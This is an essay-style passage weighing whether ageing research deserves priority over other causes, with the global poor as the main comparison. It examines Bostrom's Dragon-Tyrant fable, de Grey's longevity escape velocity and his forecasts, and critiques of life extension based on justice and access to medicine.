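Callahan, Singer and MacLean doubted that society should aim at longer lives at all. In the mid-2000s, two men working in England argued that the failure to aim at them was already costing lives. Nick Bostrom was a Swedish philosopher at Oxford, and Aubrey de Grey was a computer scientist at Cambridge who had taught himself biology. Their case comes down to four premises:

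1. Ageing kills more people than any other cause.
2. These deaths are bad for the people who die.
3. Research could prevent some of them.
4. The earlier the research succeeds, the more deaths it prevents, so each day of delay costs lives.

If all four claims are true, ageing research is urgent. But they don't show that it should come before everything else, because none of them compares ageing with another problem.

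De Grey estimated that ageing kills around 90 percent of people in industrialised countries. That figure counts heart disease, dementia and most cancers as a single cause of death, which is fair only if one research programme can act on all of them. *The irrationality of human confidence that an ageless existence would be better* (2024) argues that it isn't rational to devote ourselves to creating an ageless life, because nobody can know whether it would be better or worse than ours. But people often make large choices without that kind of knowledge, such as having a first child, and anyone who disliked a treatment for ageing could stop taking it.

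### The dragon

*The Fable of the Dragon-Tyrant* (Bostrom, 2005) tells of a dragon that no weapon can hurt. Every evening it demands ten thousand old people, and as it grows the number rises to a hundred thousand. Priests promise the victims another life, and others say the dragon usefully keeps the population down. The king builds a railway to carry people to the dragon's mountain and employs clerks, collectors and comforters, at a cost of one seventh of the economy.

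Then some scholars who study the dragon find a material that can pierce its scales, and they ask the king to pay for a missile. He is busy hunting a tiger that has killed a farmer, and he loses the petition. He puts off a second one to deal with a village's rattlesnakes. At a public hearing, his adviser on morality calls the shortness of life a blessing, but a small boy cries that he wants his granny back, and the crowd sides with the boy. The king pays, and twelve years later the missile kills the dragon. He asks why they didn't start five or ten years sooner, which could have saved millions more people.

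The dragon stands for ageing. The railway and its clerks stand for health care, which in 2005 took about a seventh of the American economy, mostly to manage the damage from ageing. The tiger and the snakes stand for smaller dangers that get attention because they are unusual. Bostrom took most of the adviser's speech from Leon Kass and other bioethicists.

Bostrom thinks that resignation to ageing made sense while nobody could do anything about it, but that stories praising resignation have now become "fatal barriers to urgently needed action". People in the fable have grown so used to the dragon that they no longer see it as bad, and they assume that because every past attack failed, every future one will. Bostrom answers worries about social disruption by saying that societies exist for the benefit of the people in them, and that staying alive usually benefits people. Bostrom also argues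 that even a short delay matters, because ageing kills about 70 people a minute. Getting a cure in 25 years rather than 24 would mean more deaths than Canada has people.

Bostrom's story complicates this lesson about speed, because a delay can save lives if it makes success more likely. A week before the launch date, the chief scientist tells the king that the missile is ready. Launching at once would save 700,000 people, but a miss would set the project back four years. The king sends her back to recheck everything. At 100,000 deaths a day, a four-year delay would kill 146 million people, so a week of checking saves lives overall if it cuts the chance of a miss by more than about half a percentage point.

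### The weapon and the tiger

Bostrom calls our position "ethically isomorphic" to that of the people in the fable, meaning alike in every morally relevant way. But by the time the king has to decide, scholars have pierced one of the dragon's scales, engineers have worked out how big the missile must be, and the chief scientist expects results in twelve to twenty years. She guarantees nothing, but she knows how to design the machine she is asking him to fund. Bostrom concedes that scientists do not agree on how to stop ageing, or even on whether it is possible. He places us somewhere between a lone sage's prediction that technology would one day kill the dragon and the experiment that pierced the scale.

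The king's other problems are also tiny. To help one farmer and one village, he neglects a monster that eats a hundred thousand people a day. In our world, even by campaigners' figures, ageing kills only eight or nine times as many people as die before the age of five. That ratio is large, but far smaller than the one in the fable.

Suppose the sage had come to court before anyone had scratched one of the dragon's scales, while a plague was killing 13,000 children a day and the king's doctors could cure it for a few coins each. A good king would pay the doctors and also fund the sage's experiments on scales, which are cheap and would show whether a weapon is possible. The fable makes a good case for funding more ageing research in this way, alongside more urgent work, but it would not persuade this king to sell his summer castle to pay for a missile.

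A missile also either kills a dragon or misses, whereas the first treatments for ageing would probably be only partly effective. That possibility matters a great deal to de Grey's argument.

### De Grey's appeal to consistency

De Grey (2005), in *Life extension, human rights, and the rational refinement of repugnance*, predicted that opposition to curing ageing would collapse under scrutiny. He observed that almost everyone welcomes slightly better health, yet many think we are better off without a great deal of extra healthy life. Like Linden later, he attributed this to people's need to cope with what they thought was inevitable, and he believed recent science had removed that excuse.

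De Grey set out the argument more fully in *Old People Are People Too* (2007), published in Cato Unbound. He used the philosopher John Rawls's method of reflective equilibrium, in which we resolve a conflict between two moral beliefs by giving up the less central one. He argued that most people reject discrimination, so they should reject the idea that old people's lives matter less. Like Harris, he saw no difference between saving lives and extending them, so he thought people who believe in the first should believe in the second. He also held that "action and inaction are morally indistinguishable", so a society that fails to look for a cure is responsible for the deaths that follow.

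This last belief was his answer to people who want to deal with preventable deaths first because ageing research will save nobody for decades. He pointed out that courts punish a murderer equally for using a gun or a booby trap, although the trap may kill much later. By the same reasoning, saving lives should matter just as much when the lives are saved later.

De Grey is right that a death in 2060 is as bad as a death this year, so a donor should not prefer bed nets merely because they work sooner. But someone who sets a booby trap makes a death likely, whereas a government that declines to fund one more laboratory changes the odds of future deaths by an unknown amount. De Grey's equation of action with inaction also gives no reason to put one cause ahead of another, because it applies to all of them. If failing to prevent a death is as bad as causing one, then a donor who pays for ageing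 research instead of bed nets does something as bad as killing the children the nets would have saved.

De Grey put the same idea in terms of rights when the surgeon Sherwin Nuland interviewed him for MIT Technology Review's *Do You Want to Live Forever?* (2005). De Grey called the right to live as long as you choose the most fundamental of all rights, and said the question was whether the end of life "should be hastened by action or inaction". Nuland, who hoped that nobody would live much past 120, thought this was sophistry.

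The history of AIDS shows what is wrong with the word "hastened". From 1996, when combinations of drugs could control HIV, a health system that withheld them was letting patients die of a treatable disease. In 1985 there were no such drugs to withhold. A government might still have been at fault then for spending too little on the search for them, but to prove that, a critic would have had to show that the research had good prospects and that the money was doing less good elsewhere. There is no cure for ageing to withhold either, so de Grey can only accuse society of spending too little on the search.

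### Longevity escape velocity

In a passage from *Ending Aging*, his 2007 book with Michael Rae, that also appears in Edge's *Bootstrapping Our Way to an Ageless Future*, de Grey considers treatments that would add only a couple of decades to the lives of people in rich countries. He concedes that if he had a few billion dollars to give away, he would be "quite hesitant" to spend it on such treatments when he could do as much or more for the world's poor. His case for giving ageing priority therefore depends on a much larger gain.

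He expected that gain to come from repeated repairs. He sorted the damage that ageing does to cells and tissues into seven kinds, and proposed to repair it rather than slow it down. The first treatments would miss some of it. Suppose they arrive in 2031 and rejuvenate a group of 60-year-olds, who take until 2051 to become biologically 60 again. By then they are 80, and the 2031 treatments would help them much less, because more of their damage is of kinds those treatments can't repair. But researchers have had twenty years to improve the treatments. If the new version gives these people another twenty years, there is time to develop a third, and so on. Mice could never benefit in this way, since even tripling their remaining life would give researchers only two years.

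De Grey named the necessary rate of progress longevity escape velocity, which *Escape Velocity* (De Grey, 2004) had already quantified. At the ages when most people die, the risk of death rises by about 10 percent with each birthday, so cutting the risk at every age by 10 percent a year would cancel out the rise. A woman of 80 with a 5 percent chance of dying this year would normally face a 5.5 percent chance at 81, but medicine would have reduced that to about 5 percent by then. With any faster progress, her risk would fall each year.

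De Grey calculated that if this rate began and never slowed, the first person to reach 1,000 would probably be only five to ten years younger than the first to reach 150. A short delay could then deprive some people of centuries of life, which makes the premise about delay much stronger.

To keep ahead of ageing, medicine would have to add roughly a year of life expectancy every year, well beyond any pace in the historical record. According to Bostrom (2005), in *Recent Developments in the Ethics, Science, and Politics of Life-Extension*, life expectancy in the country with the longest lives had risen by a steady three months a year for 150 years.

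De Grey's evidence that it could was the history of technology. Inventors failed for centuries to build a flying machine, but after the Wright brothers succeeded, Lindbergh crossed the Atlantic within 24 years, the first jet airliner followed 22 years later, and Concorde 20 years after that. He argued that breakthroughs are hard to predict but improvements to them come reliably. However, technologies can stall when the next improvement costs too much. Airlines retired Concorde, his own example, in 2003 and have flown nothing as fast since.

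Biology may set limits too. The model in *Somatic mutations impose an entropic upper bound on human lifespan* gives a median lifespan of 146 to 194 years if researchers eliminated every cause of ageing except mutations in the body's cells. It assumes that nobody learns to reduce the mutations or replace worn-out organs, and de Grey hoped to deal with part of the problem by replacing people's stem cells about every ten years. But the estimate suggests that a single unsolved cause of ageing could limit lifespan to about twice its present length.

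### How de Grey's forecasts have fared

De Grey wanted to start with mice because he thought a dramatic result in an ordinary middle-aged mouse would end the public's resignation to ageing almost overnight. He called this milestone robust mouse rejuvenation, and in 2004 he saw a high probability of reaching it within ten years if the work received about $100 million a year. He thought treatments for humans would take at least 25 years and possibly 100. By January 2019 he gave the mouse milestone a 50 percent chance within three years, according to a Lifeboat Foundation post. SENS Research Foundation's *Defeating Aging by 2036* records that in 2021 he gave a 50 percent chance that medicine would control ageing in people within 15 years.

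Nobody has yet reached the mouse milestone, although de Grey has made it easier. In his earlier definition, treatment had to triple the remaining life of two-year-old mice, adding about two years. His current organisation, the LEV Foundation, asks for 12 extra months in mice that start treatment at 18 months old.

The foundation's first large study combined four treatments, including the drug rapamycin and stem cells transplanted from young donors, in 1,000 middle-aged mice. The last mouse died in February 2025. LEV Foundation's *Robust Mouse Rejuvenation* calls the outcome a "qualified win" because the mice lived longer on average, but the longest-lived did not live radically longer. Among females, rapamycin alone did nearly as well as all four treatments together. In *The Mouse That Could Change Everything*, de Grey acknowledges that no treatment begun in middle age has come close to adding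 a full year to the lives of normal mice, and that rapamycin might add three or four months. A second study will try at least eight treatments, and the foundation expects significant results in 2028, according to its *Progress at LEVF* (2025).

Some of this is not de Grey's fault. He made his 2004 forecast conditional on funding that never came, and his foundation has struggled to find the $5 million it needs for the second study. He also gave only even odds, so a miss was as likely as a success. Still, if the second study succeeds, the milestone will arrive fourteen years after the date he first gave, and he had always expected the human treatments to take at least another decade or two. His forecast for 2036 could still come true, but the record so far gives little reason to rely heavily on it.

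### The Dublin Longevity Declaration

Other scientists who want more money for ageing research have been more cautious. In 2023 de Grey and Martin O'Dea, who runs a longevity conference in Dublin, enlisted the biologist Brian Kennedy as main author of the Dublin Longevity Declaration. The declaration, which does not use the term "escape velocity", drew more than a thousand signatures in two days, according to *Dublin Longevity Declaration Off to a Good Start*. De Grey credited Kennedy and O'Dea with finding wording that enough scientists could accept.

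In the text reprinted in Fight Aging!'s *The Dublin Longevity Declaration*, the signatories admit that the drugs now exciting researchers may add only five or ten years to average healthspan and may not lengthen the longest lives at all. They write of radical life extension that "no one can answer that question with certainty". They still want billions of dollars for research, which they expect to pay for itself many times over.

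So the gain these experts think likely soon is even smaller than the one de Grey had said he would hesitate to fund ahead of aid to the poor. Signing also does not commit anyone to the priority claim.

The text also weakens one of de Grey's replies to people who, like Callahan, want medicine to relieve old age without prolonging it. De Grey had argued that this was biologically implausible because healthy people rarely die, so whatever keeps people healthy will also keep them alive. But the signatories think that exercise, and perhaps many other current methods, may lengthen healthspan more than lifespan.

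### "Forced ageing"

Zhuang Zhuang Han, a doctoral student at Cambridge, and João Pedro de Magalhães, a biologist at Birmingham, wrote *The ethics case for longevity science* partly because they thought both sides argued too much about consequences. They start from duties instead. They say that life has value in itself, whatever a person produces, and that people have a claim to run their own lives. To do that, people need more than to be left alone. They also need the health and mental ability to make and carry out plans. Ageing damages both, so they argue that medicine's ordinary duties already extend to it.

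Ageing needed no justification while nobody could affect it. Han and de Magalhães argue that animal experiments have changed this, and that ageing now continues partly because of choices about research. They call this "forced ageing", meaning that people remain exposed to a harmful process that scientists could, in principle, learn to treat. They say the term implies no coercion or blame, but they conclude that the burden of proof now falls on defenders of forced ageing to explain why preventable suffering should continue.

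This argument relies heavily on the words "in principle". Han and de Magalhães themselves consider a single decisive breakthrough highly unlikely. In Lifespan Research Institute's *João Pedro de Magalhães on the Ethics of Longevity*, de Magalhães admits that a cure "isn't happening anytime soon" and says that the most robust method of slowing ageing is still calorie restriction, which researchers first demonstrated in animals in 1935. Nets and drugs can already prevent malaria deaths, whereas scientists might one day learn to prevent the suffering caused by ageing. By the same definition, then, malaria is forced on its victims to a much greater degree.

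Anyone who wants to stop the research does bear the burden of proof, just as they would for cancer treatment. But a minister who spends the same money on bed nets is not defending ageing and owes no special explanation. The two writers accept that health systems must weigh costs and benefits when choosing between treatments, and ageing research would have to compete on those terms.

Their appeal to duty doesn't solve this problem. People who reason from duties usually hold that killing is worse than failing to save, but Han and de Magalhães treat that distinction as a bias when harm is predictable and preventable. Without that distinction, a health system has a duty to prevent every such harm and still has to decide which to prevent first.

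Because Han and de Magalhães put existing people first, they would rather see fewer births than withhold treatment from the living. But that priority supports ageing research only if the research succeeds soon. If a cure took a hundred years, as de Grey once allowed it might, almost everyone alive today would be dead by then, and the cure would help future people, to whom Han and de Magalhães give less weight. De Grey told Nuland that his own reason was our duty "to give future generations the choice".

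Han and de Magalhães also argue for a large programme on the grounds that longer lives would make people plan further ahead and that the research would benefit other sciences, as the Apollo programme did. Ageing research probably would benefit other sciences, but so would an equally large programme on malaria or clean energy.

### From "very bad" to "first"

*Self‐Giving and Reflections on Life Extension* quotes Linden's view that "nothing is more important than preventing good people from dying". He moves too quickly from the claim that death is bad to the claim that preventing it should come first. Even if he is right, his view applies to a woman who dies in childbirth as much as to a man who dies of heart failure at 88.

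To compare ageing with other causes, a donor has to estimate how likely a grant is to bring a cure forward, and by how much. Using Bostrom's figure of 100,000 deaths a day, a grant with a one in ten chance of bringing a cure forward by a week would save 70,000 lives on average. If the chance were one in ten thousand, it would save 70. Ageing kills the same number of people in both cases, so a donor can't judge the grant from the death toll alone.

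An earlier start also helps only if the research doesn't have to wait for something else. A larger budget for ageing research in 1950 would have achieved little, because biologists had not yet worked out the structure of DNA. De Grey believed we were already close enough that the pace of progress depended only on effort. Yet one of his proposals was to protect certain genes by copying them to a safer part of the cell. This requires a way to deliver genes safely to every cell in the body, and he wrote in 2007 that nobody had one.

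The same reasoning favours spending more than governments do now. Testing combinations of treatments in mice costs a few million dollars and can show whether the larger sums are worth spending. In the fable, too, the scholars pierced the scale before the king had given them anything, and only then did it make sense for him to pay for the missile.

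## From 2007: the objection that life extension neglects the poor

In 2007, the Dutch ethicists Martien Pijnenburg and Carlo Leget argued that research meant to lengthen human life is unjust. People in rich countries lived for 70 to 80 years on average, while life expectancy in several African countries was below 40. They said a treatment for ageing would go first to the people who already lived longest, so it would widen the gap. They thought that anyone judging a new development in medicine must ask whether it will make the world more just, and that life extension would not.

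According to Bio Based Press' *Rejuvenation through biotechnology, for whom?* (2018), they also thought researchers would gain far more years of life by curing the diseases that kill many people in poor countries, and getting the cures to patients, than by working on life extension. Their two other arguments, which would apply even in an equal world, were that extra years are valuable only if people spend them in meaningful relationships, and that the great spiritual traditions teach people to be less concerned with themselves. They considered the argument from justice the most compelling.

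Pijnenburg and Leget did not object to research on the diseases of old age, only to research whose main aim is to extend people's lives beyond the average life expectancy. In their view, people have a right to live to the average, but further years are an enhancement to which the idea of a right doesn't apply.

The effect of this rule depends on which average they meant. If they meant the world average, which was about 66 in 2005, an American who wanted cancer treatment at 70 would be asking for an enhancement. If they meant each country's own average, people would have a right to fewer than 40 years in the poorest countries and nearly 80 in the richest, which repeats the inequality the two ethicists complained about.

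It is also hard to oppose longer lives while welcoming cures for the diseases of old age. Harris had pointed out in 2002 that a very long life might come as a side effect of treating heart disease, cancer or dementia. Doctors could hardly tell a patient of 50 that she must die because the only cure would let her live to 200.

Critics who say that life extension neglects the poor may be making any of three complaints, which need different replies: that the research takes money from the poor, that only the rich will get the treatments, or that a long-lived elite will care less about justice.

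### Where the money would have gone

The diversion objection is strongest when the critic concedes most of what campaigners say. Even if long life is good, the research will succeed, and the treatment will one day be cheap, a donor who pays for the research would still be leaving children to die this year of preventable diseases. The critic can argue this without calling for a ban or claiming that old people matter less.

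Bill Gates, the Microsoft co-founder whose foundation spends heavily on malaria, made this point more bluntly in January 2015 while answering questions on Reddit. He said it seemed "pretty egocentric" for rich people to fund research to help them live longer while the world still had malaria and tuberculosis, though he admitted that living longer would be nice.

A selfish donor can still pay for a drug that helps everyone, so the donor's motive matters less than what the money would otherwise have bought. Google founded Calico in 2013 to look for ways to extend life, and Jeff Bezos and Peter Thiel invested in Unity Biotechnology, which worked on age-related disease. Investors like these expect a profit, and without ageing research they would probably have bought shares in something else, so their investments took little from the poor. Government grants and charitable gifts are different,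 because they come from the same budgets that pay for bed nets. Gates put $50 million of his own money into a fund for dementia research in 2017, so he evidently thought some research on old age was worth paying for while malaria continued.

The number of good scientists is also limited. A biologist whom Calico hires can't also work on tuberculosis, for which doctors still rely on a vaccine first used in 1921. Rennie and Mupenda (2008), in *Living apart together*, similarly complained that their own profession, bioethics, paid too much attention to new technologies such as face transplants, which affect a small minority, and too little to the health inequalities that affect most people. In *Aging, Logic and Bioethics*, Rennie mocked the idea that ethicists should do "PR work for the anti-aging enhancement industry".

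The American philosopher Larry Temkin doubted that rich societies made good use of the years they already had. *Is living longer living better?* (Temkin, 2008) recommends that we favour living well over living longer. In the Public Ethics Radio interview *Larry Temkin on Extending Human Lifespans* (2008), he said that longer life might be better for each of us, but he was fairly sure that it would not make a better world. One reason was that a society with few deaths would have to restrict births, and he thought much of the value in human lives lay in the love between parents and children. Another was that American cities built $500 million stadiums while failing to fund inner-city schools. He added that babies in some poor American districts died at higher rates than in many developing countries, a few blocks from hospitals that resembled five-star hotels.

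Temkin's stadium example helps both sides. Linden puts funding for American research on the biology of ageing at less than $430 million a year, so one of Temkin's stadiums cost more than a year of that research. A critic who wants money for the poor could seek it from stadiums first. But defenders of life extension can't excuse one bad use of money by pointing to a worse one, and campaigners want far more than $430 million.

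Carolyn Ringel, Michael Ringel and Arthur Caplan reply in *Why We Can Thrive past Seventy‐Five* that ageing affects everyone, which makes research on it "one of the most egalitarian uses of health care resources". But children who die of malaria at three never grow old. A need that everyone shares also doesn't make spending on it egalitarian. A housing budget, for example, is egalitarian only if it reaches people without decent homes.

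In *The ethics case for longevity science*, Han and de Magalhães appeal to John Rawls's "veil of ignorance", a thought experiment in which people choose the rules of their society without knowing who they will be. They argue that people who didn't know whether their best years would come early or late would want to protect the later ones. That seems right, but people who also didn't know which country they would be born in would want to insure themselves against dying at three. They would buy the bed nets first, and would probably also pay for some ageing research, since most of them could expect to grow old.

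Colin Farrelly, a Canadian political theorist, has given a better reply in a series of papers since 2008. He argues that ageing is the main cause of disease in poor countries as well as rich ones, so a treatment for it would not be a luxury for the rich. About three quarters of deaths from heart disease, cancer, diabetes and other non-communicable diseases occur in low- and middle-income countries. That share is less striking given that those countries contain more than four fifths of the world's people. But Ashwin and colleagues' figures on the loss of healthy years support his argument even in the poorest countries.

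Farrelly's argument shows that old people in poor countries have a serious claim to help, but they might benefit more from medicines that already exist. Pills that lower blood pressure cost a few dollars a year and prevent strokes and heart attacks, yet only about one in five people with high blood pressure has it under control. A government that wanted to help ageing people in poor countries could begin by providing these pills while scientists look for better treatments.

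*Healthcare Priorities* also gives the philosopher Christine Overall's reply to the fair innings idea that old people have already had their share. She points out that racism, sexism and discrimination against disabled people keep many from enjoying much of life even if they live a long time. A woman who spent sixty years in poverty may have missed more than a rich man who dies at fifty. This is a reason to consider how people have lived as well as how long, but it supports extra help for poor old people much more than for old people in general.

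### Denying a good to some because others can't have it

The second complaint starts from inequalities that already exist. Wareham (2017) notes that a Japanese person can expect about 30 more healthy years than a Sierra Leonean, and that life expectancy differs by around 15 years between richer and poorer American counties. Wareham expects these gaps to grow if treatments for ageing reach the market.

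Harris agrees that they probably would. He predicts that mortals and people who do not age will live side by side, first in different countries and then within the same ones, and he considers justice the main ethical problem with life extension. But he denies that this is a reason to forbid it. If twins both have cancer and doctors can cure only one, nobody thinks they should let both die. European hospitals perform many organ transplants while poor countries perform few or none. Harris says that Europeans don't usually consider themselves wicked for this, "but perhaps we should". The solution is to share the treatment more fairly, and nobody proposes outlawing transplants until everyone can have one.

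He added that critics can't complain about unequal access to a longer life if it is not worth having. This is awkward for Pijnenburg and Leget, who rely on both objections. They can still say that the money is wasted, and the waste is worse if the treatment is worthless.

Davis reaches the same conclusion as Harris in an article for The Conversation. He calls a ban "equality by denial" and cites the philosopher Richard Arneson's objection to levelling down, which means making some people worse off without making anyone better off. Davis thinks that society should subsidise access as far as it can afford to, and that a ban would only delay the treatment becoming cheap enough for everyone.

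But a ban is not always levelling down, because denying a treatment to the rich could benefit everybody else. Davis concedes that people who live for extra decades or centuries would have longer to consolidate their advantages. A billion dollars that earns 4 percent a year above inflation grows to about $7 billion in 50 years and about $50 billion in 100. If that money buys influence over laws and wages, the owner's long life makes poorer people worse off. In a review of Davis's 2018 book *New Methuselahs*, Agar says that Davis acknowledges possible bad effects on society but plays them down. Even so, a government could protect other people by taxing the fortune, without shortening its owner's life.

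Davis also describes a subtler way life extension could harm people who don't get it. If you die at 80 while your rich neighbours live to 190, you may have lost 110 years rather than ten. He suggests counting the extra years in proportion to your chance of getting them, so a 20 percent chance of another 100 years makes your death worse by 20 years. By this measure, a villager with no chance of getting the treatment, the person critics worry about most, loses nothing extra. Davis thinks the harm is real but too small to justify a ban.

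Harris and Davis have a good case against banning life extension, but it doesn't support the priority claim, because they compare a world in which some people get the treatment with one in which nobody does. Harris's doctors can treat the curable twin without making the other worse off. Suppose instead that the family can afford an operation for only one twin, and that it would give one of them five more years or the other fifty. Nobody would forbid the five-year operation, but most people would pay for the fifty-year one. A donor choosing between ageing research and bed nets is in the same position as the family.

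### How long poor countries have waited for medicines

Defenders of life extension often say that the poor will not have to wait long. Davis compares the treatment to television sets, which at first only the wealthy owned. Han and de Magalhães cite antibiotics, vaccines and mobile phones, and conclude that unfair access is a distribution problem and no reason to stop research. De Magalhães has an interest in the question as chief scientific officer of a rejuvenation company, but the claim that prices fall is easy to check against the historical record.

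Drug combinations that control HIV cost about $12,000 per patient a year in the 1990s, according to a contributor to Daily Nous' *Philosophers On Access to Medicine*, and millions of people outside Europe and the United States went without them. In February 2001 the Indian company Cipla offered a generic version to the charity Médecins Sans Frontières for $350 a year. Even so, only about 400,000 people in low- and middle-income countries were taking such drugs at the end of 2003, though the number reached 3 million by the end of 2007.

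AIDS killed more than ten million people between 1996 and 2004, most of them in Africa. Life expectancy in sub-Saharan Africa had peaked in the early 1990s, and *Demographic, epidemiological, and health transitions* reports that by 2010 Zimbabwe's had fallen back to pre-1950 levels. HIV drugs now cost poor countries less than $50 per patient a year, and about three quarters of the world's people with HIV take them.

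The price of HIV drugs fell for largely political reasons, unlike the price of televisions. India then granted patents only on methods of making medicines, not on the medicines themselves, so its companies could legally copy the drugs. Thirty-nine drug companies sued the South African government over a law that would have let it import cheaper versions, but dropped the case in 2001 after worldwide protests. Rich governments then paid much of the bill through the Global Fund, which began work in 2002, and the American programme PEPFAR, which began in 2003. India has granted full patents on new medicines since 2005, so its companies could not legally copy a new drug for ageing unless the patent owner agreed or the government overrode the patent.

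Other medicines have reached poorer countries much faster, or much more slowly:

| Treatment | In rich countries | In poorer countries |
|---|---|---|
| Insulin for diabetes | From 1922 | A century later, about half of the people in the world who needed it for type 2 diabetes went without |
| Combination drugs for HIV | From 1996, at about $12,000 a year | Generic version on offer from 2001 at $350 a year; 3 million patients by the end of 2007 |
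| Sofosbuvir for hepatitis C | From December 2013, at $84,000 a course | Egypt bought it in 2014 at $900 a course |
| Lenacapavir, an injection that prevents HIV | From June 2025, at about $28,000 a year | Zambia and Eswatini received first doses in November 2025 |

Lenacapavir reached Africa in five months because the Global Fund and PEPFAR already existed and were willing to pay. Donors have built nothing comparable for the diseases of old age. Insulin is probably a closer guide to a treatment for ageing, since health services have to supply it to patients for the rest of their lives. It is also cheap to make but still does not reach everyone who needs it, so a low price alone would not guarantee access to an ageing treatment.

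Whether the poor would benefit from a treatment for ageing depends largely on what the treatment is. Metformin and rapamycin are old enough for any manufacturer to copy, so if one of them slowed ageing in people, poor countries could afford it almost at once. Ringel, Ringel and Caplan argue that prevention is usually simpler and cheaper than late treatment, and give good sleep and strong friendships as examples, though people can have those without further research. Gene therapies for rare diseases can cost more than $2 million per patient, and an ageing treatment that worked in the same way might stay too expensive for poor countries for decades. Governments and donors could reduce this risk by favouring research on cheap pills, so justice has some bearing on what scientists should study as well as on who gets the results.

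The history of HIV drugs also counts against the test that Pijnenburg and Leget proposed. In 1996 the drugs made the world less equal, because rich patients recovered while poor ones died. If funders had stopped the research for that reason, they would have prevented a discovery that now keeps some 20 million Africans alive. It would be better to judge research by who is likely to have the treatment after ten or twenty years, and by what the funders will do to speed up access.

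Waiting could do far more harm if de Grey is right about longevity escape velocity. If poor countries waited as long for treatment as they did for HIV drugs, a whole generation there could grow too frail to benefit, while people of the same age in rich countries escaped ageing altogether. So the more a campaigner expects from the research, the less reassuring it is to say that prices will eventually fall.

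### Fellow citizens with different lifespans

Years of unequal access might also change how rich people see the poor. In *Life Extension and Civic Virtue*, an article in the AMA Journal of Ethics, the American philosopher Michael Blake (2025) begins with the idea that a democracy needs citizens who listen to one another and sometimes accept less than they could get because other people's interests matter. He follows Rawls in treating this as a skill that people have to learn and keep practising.

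Blake thinks the skill survives partly because rich and poor lives have a similar shape. Rich and poor people can both expect a 30th and a 50th birthday, and they have similarly mixed feelings about them. In *A Christmas Carol*, Scrooge's nephew says that at Christmas people think of those below them as "fellow-passengers to the grave", not as another race of creatures.

Blake then imagines a treatment that raises the average lifespan from 80 to 160 and goes mostly to the rich. Turning 50 would no longer mean the same thing to everyone, and choosing a career or a partner would feel different to people with time to start again. Blake fears that the rich would come to see the poor as a different and lesser kind of creature and find it harder to treat them as equals.

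He has some evidence for parts of this. Studies suggest that wealthy people tend to blame poverty on the failings of the poor, or even on something like biological difference. Rich Americans with diabetes are also more likely to get GLP-1 drugs, the class that includes Ozempic. But the studies of attitudes concern differences in money, and extending their findings to differences in lifespan is conjecture.

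Women outlive men by about five years on average, and by around ten in Russia, but do not regard them as another species. Blake could answer that men and women live in the same families, while rich and poor often live in separate neighbourhoods. The richest 1 percent of American men live nearly 15 years longer than the poorest 1 percent, but nobody has shown that this gap, separately from the gap in wealth, makes the rich less willing to help. A treatment that added three years would probably change little, but no society has experience of one that gave some citizens an extra 80.

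Blake doesn't claim his argument is decisive. He thinks there may be good enough reasons to extend life even if access is unequal, and he expects the treatments to arrive before societies become much more equal. His worry is a reason to subsidise them from the start, because decades of separation could do harm that a later fall in price would not undo.

### Whether a just economy has to come first

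Someone can hate death as much as de Grey does and still put the poor first. *The Moral Case For Life Extension Research*, a 2017 essay in the left-wing American magazine Current Affairs, calls death an "abridgment of human freedom" because it takes away people's power to decide how their lives will go. The writer hopes for several thousand years of life and wants to pay for the research with money that governments now spend on weapons, so the poor would give up nothing.

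The writer treats inequality as the most serious objection. American life expectancy already differs by as much as 20 years between a Native American reservation in the Dakotas and a wealthy suburb in Colorado. The writer finds the prospect of a world in which billionaires never died and everyone else did so horrifying that they would rather nobody had a longer life. Arneson would call this preference levelling down, but the writer fears that such a world would bring a new kind of feudalism, which would harm the people at the bottom.

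The essay therefore puts reform ahead of life extension. It argues that everyone should be able to live to 80 before anyone tries to raise the average to 85 or 15,000, and that this requires an economy in which the rich can't buy better medical care. The writer concludes, "We must solve life before we solve death," and adds that we must solve death too.

That order conflicts with the writer's belief, much like de Grey's, that failing to prevent deaths is hardly different from inflicting them. Suppose a just economy takes 50 years to build and the research takes another 50. At Bostrom's figure of 100,000 deaths a day, waiting to begin the research would lead to about 1.8 billion more deaths. The writer could avoid this by letting scientists start now while reformers work on the health system, since the system only needs to be fair by the time the treatment is sold. The danger is that the research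 could succeed before the reforms do, and the rich would buy the results.

The philosopher Thomas Pogge had already suggested a way to reduce that danger. Answering a question on the website AskPhilosophers, Pogge (2006) saw nothing wrong with a world in which everyone lived for 500 years. A steady population of 10 billion would then need 20 million births a year instead of 125 million. He objected to a world in which a minority lived that long, at a cost that helped keep most people's lives short and miserable.

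He thought the real world was already close to this, and wrote that poverty cut short a fifth of all human lives before the age of five. That is roughly right as a share of deaths at the time, when about ten million of the 57 million people who died each year were young children. But about 131 million children were born each year, so the share who died before five was closer to one in thirteen. Children under five now account for about 8 percent of deaths, so the contrast between the neglected young and the pampered old is less stark than it was, though still shocking.

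Pogge blamed the way companies earn money from new medicines. A patent lets a company charge high prices for a time, so companies neglect the diseases of people who can't pay. He proposed that governments pool public money and pay companies according to the years of healthy life their medicines add. Any manufacturer could then copy the medicines, and competition would bring prices down to little more than the cost of production. Because it is cheaper to save years of life among poor children and young adults than among people in their eighties, companies would work on those first. They would turn to extending life once the cheaper opportunities ran out, and humanity would move together towards lifespans of 500 years.

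Governments have never set up such a fund on the scale Pogge had in mind. It would also be hard to measure how many years a medicine adds, especially a drug for ageing whose full effect might take decades to appear. But the scheme answers the complaint about access without delaying research or requiring a new economic system first. It also doesn't necessarily put ageing last. Pogge assumed that adding years to old people's lives would remain expensive. If a pill costing a few cents a day gave everyone three more healthy years, companies could earn large rewards for it straight away, and the poorest countries could buy it at close to cost.

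## From 2013: comparing ageing research with other uses of money

In 2013 American health economists estimated that slower ageing would be worth $7.1 trillion to the United States over fifty years. Supporters of ageing research have used this figure, and others like it, to argue that the research is among the best investments governments could make. Critics who say life extension neglects the poor think the same money would do more good elsewhere. To test either claim, a donor needs to know how much each cause already gets and what an extra dollar would achieve.

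### What each cause receives

The US National Institute on Aging spends about $4.5 billion a year, more than half of it on Alzheimer's disease and related dementias. Its Division of Aging Biology, which funds research into why bodies decline, gets far less, though campaigners who want to raise its budget give different figures for it. Alliance for Longevity Initiatives' *Realigning for Impact*, a letter for supporters to send to Congress, puts it at $346 million, while another campaign's *Petition to Increase Appropriations to the National Institute on Aging* puts it at $440 million. The scientist and writer Andrew Steele, quoted in Freethink's *The longevity movement is growing — but it needs to go global*, estimates $300 million to $400 million, or about a dollar per American. On any of these figures, the division gets less than a tenth of the institute's money and less than 1 percent of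 the roughly $48 billion that goes to the National Institutes of Health.

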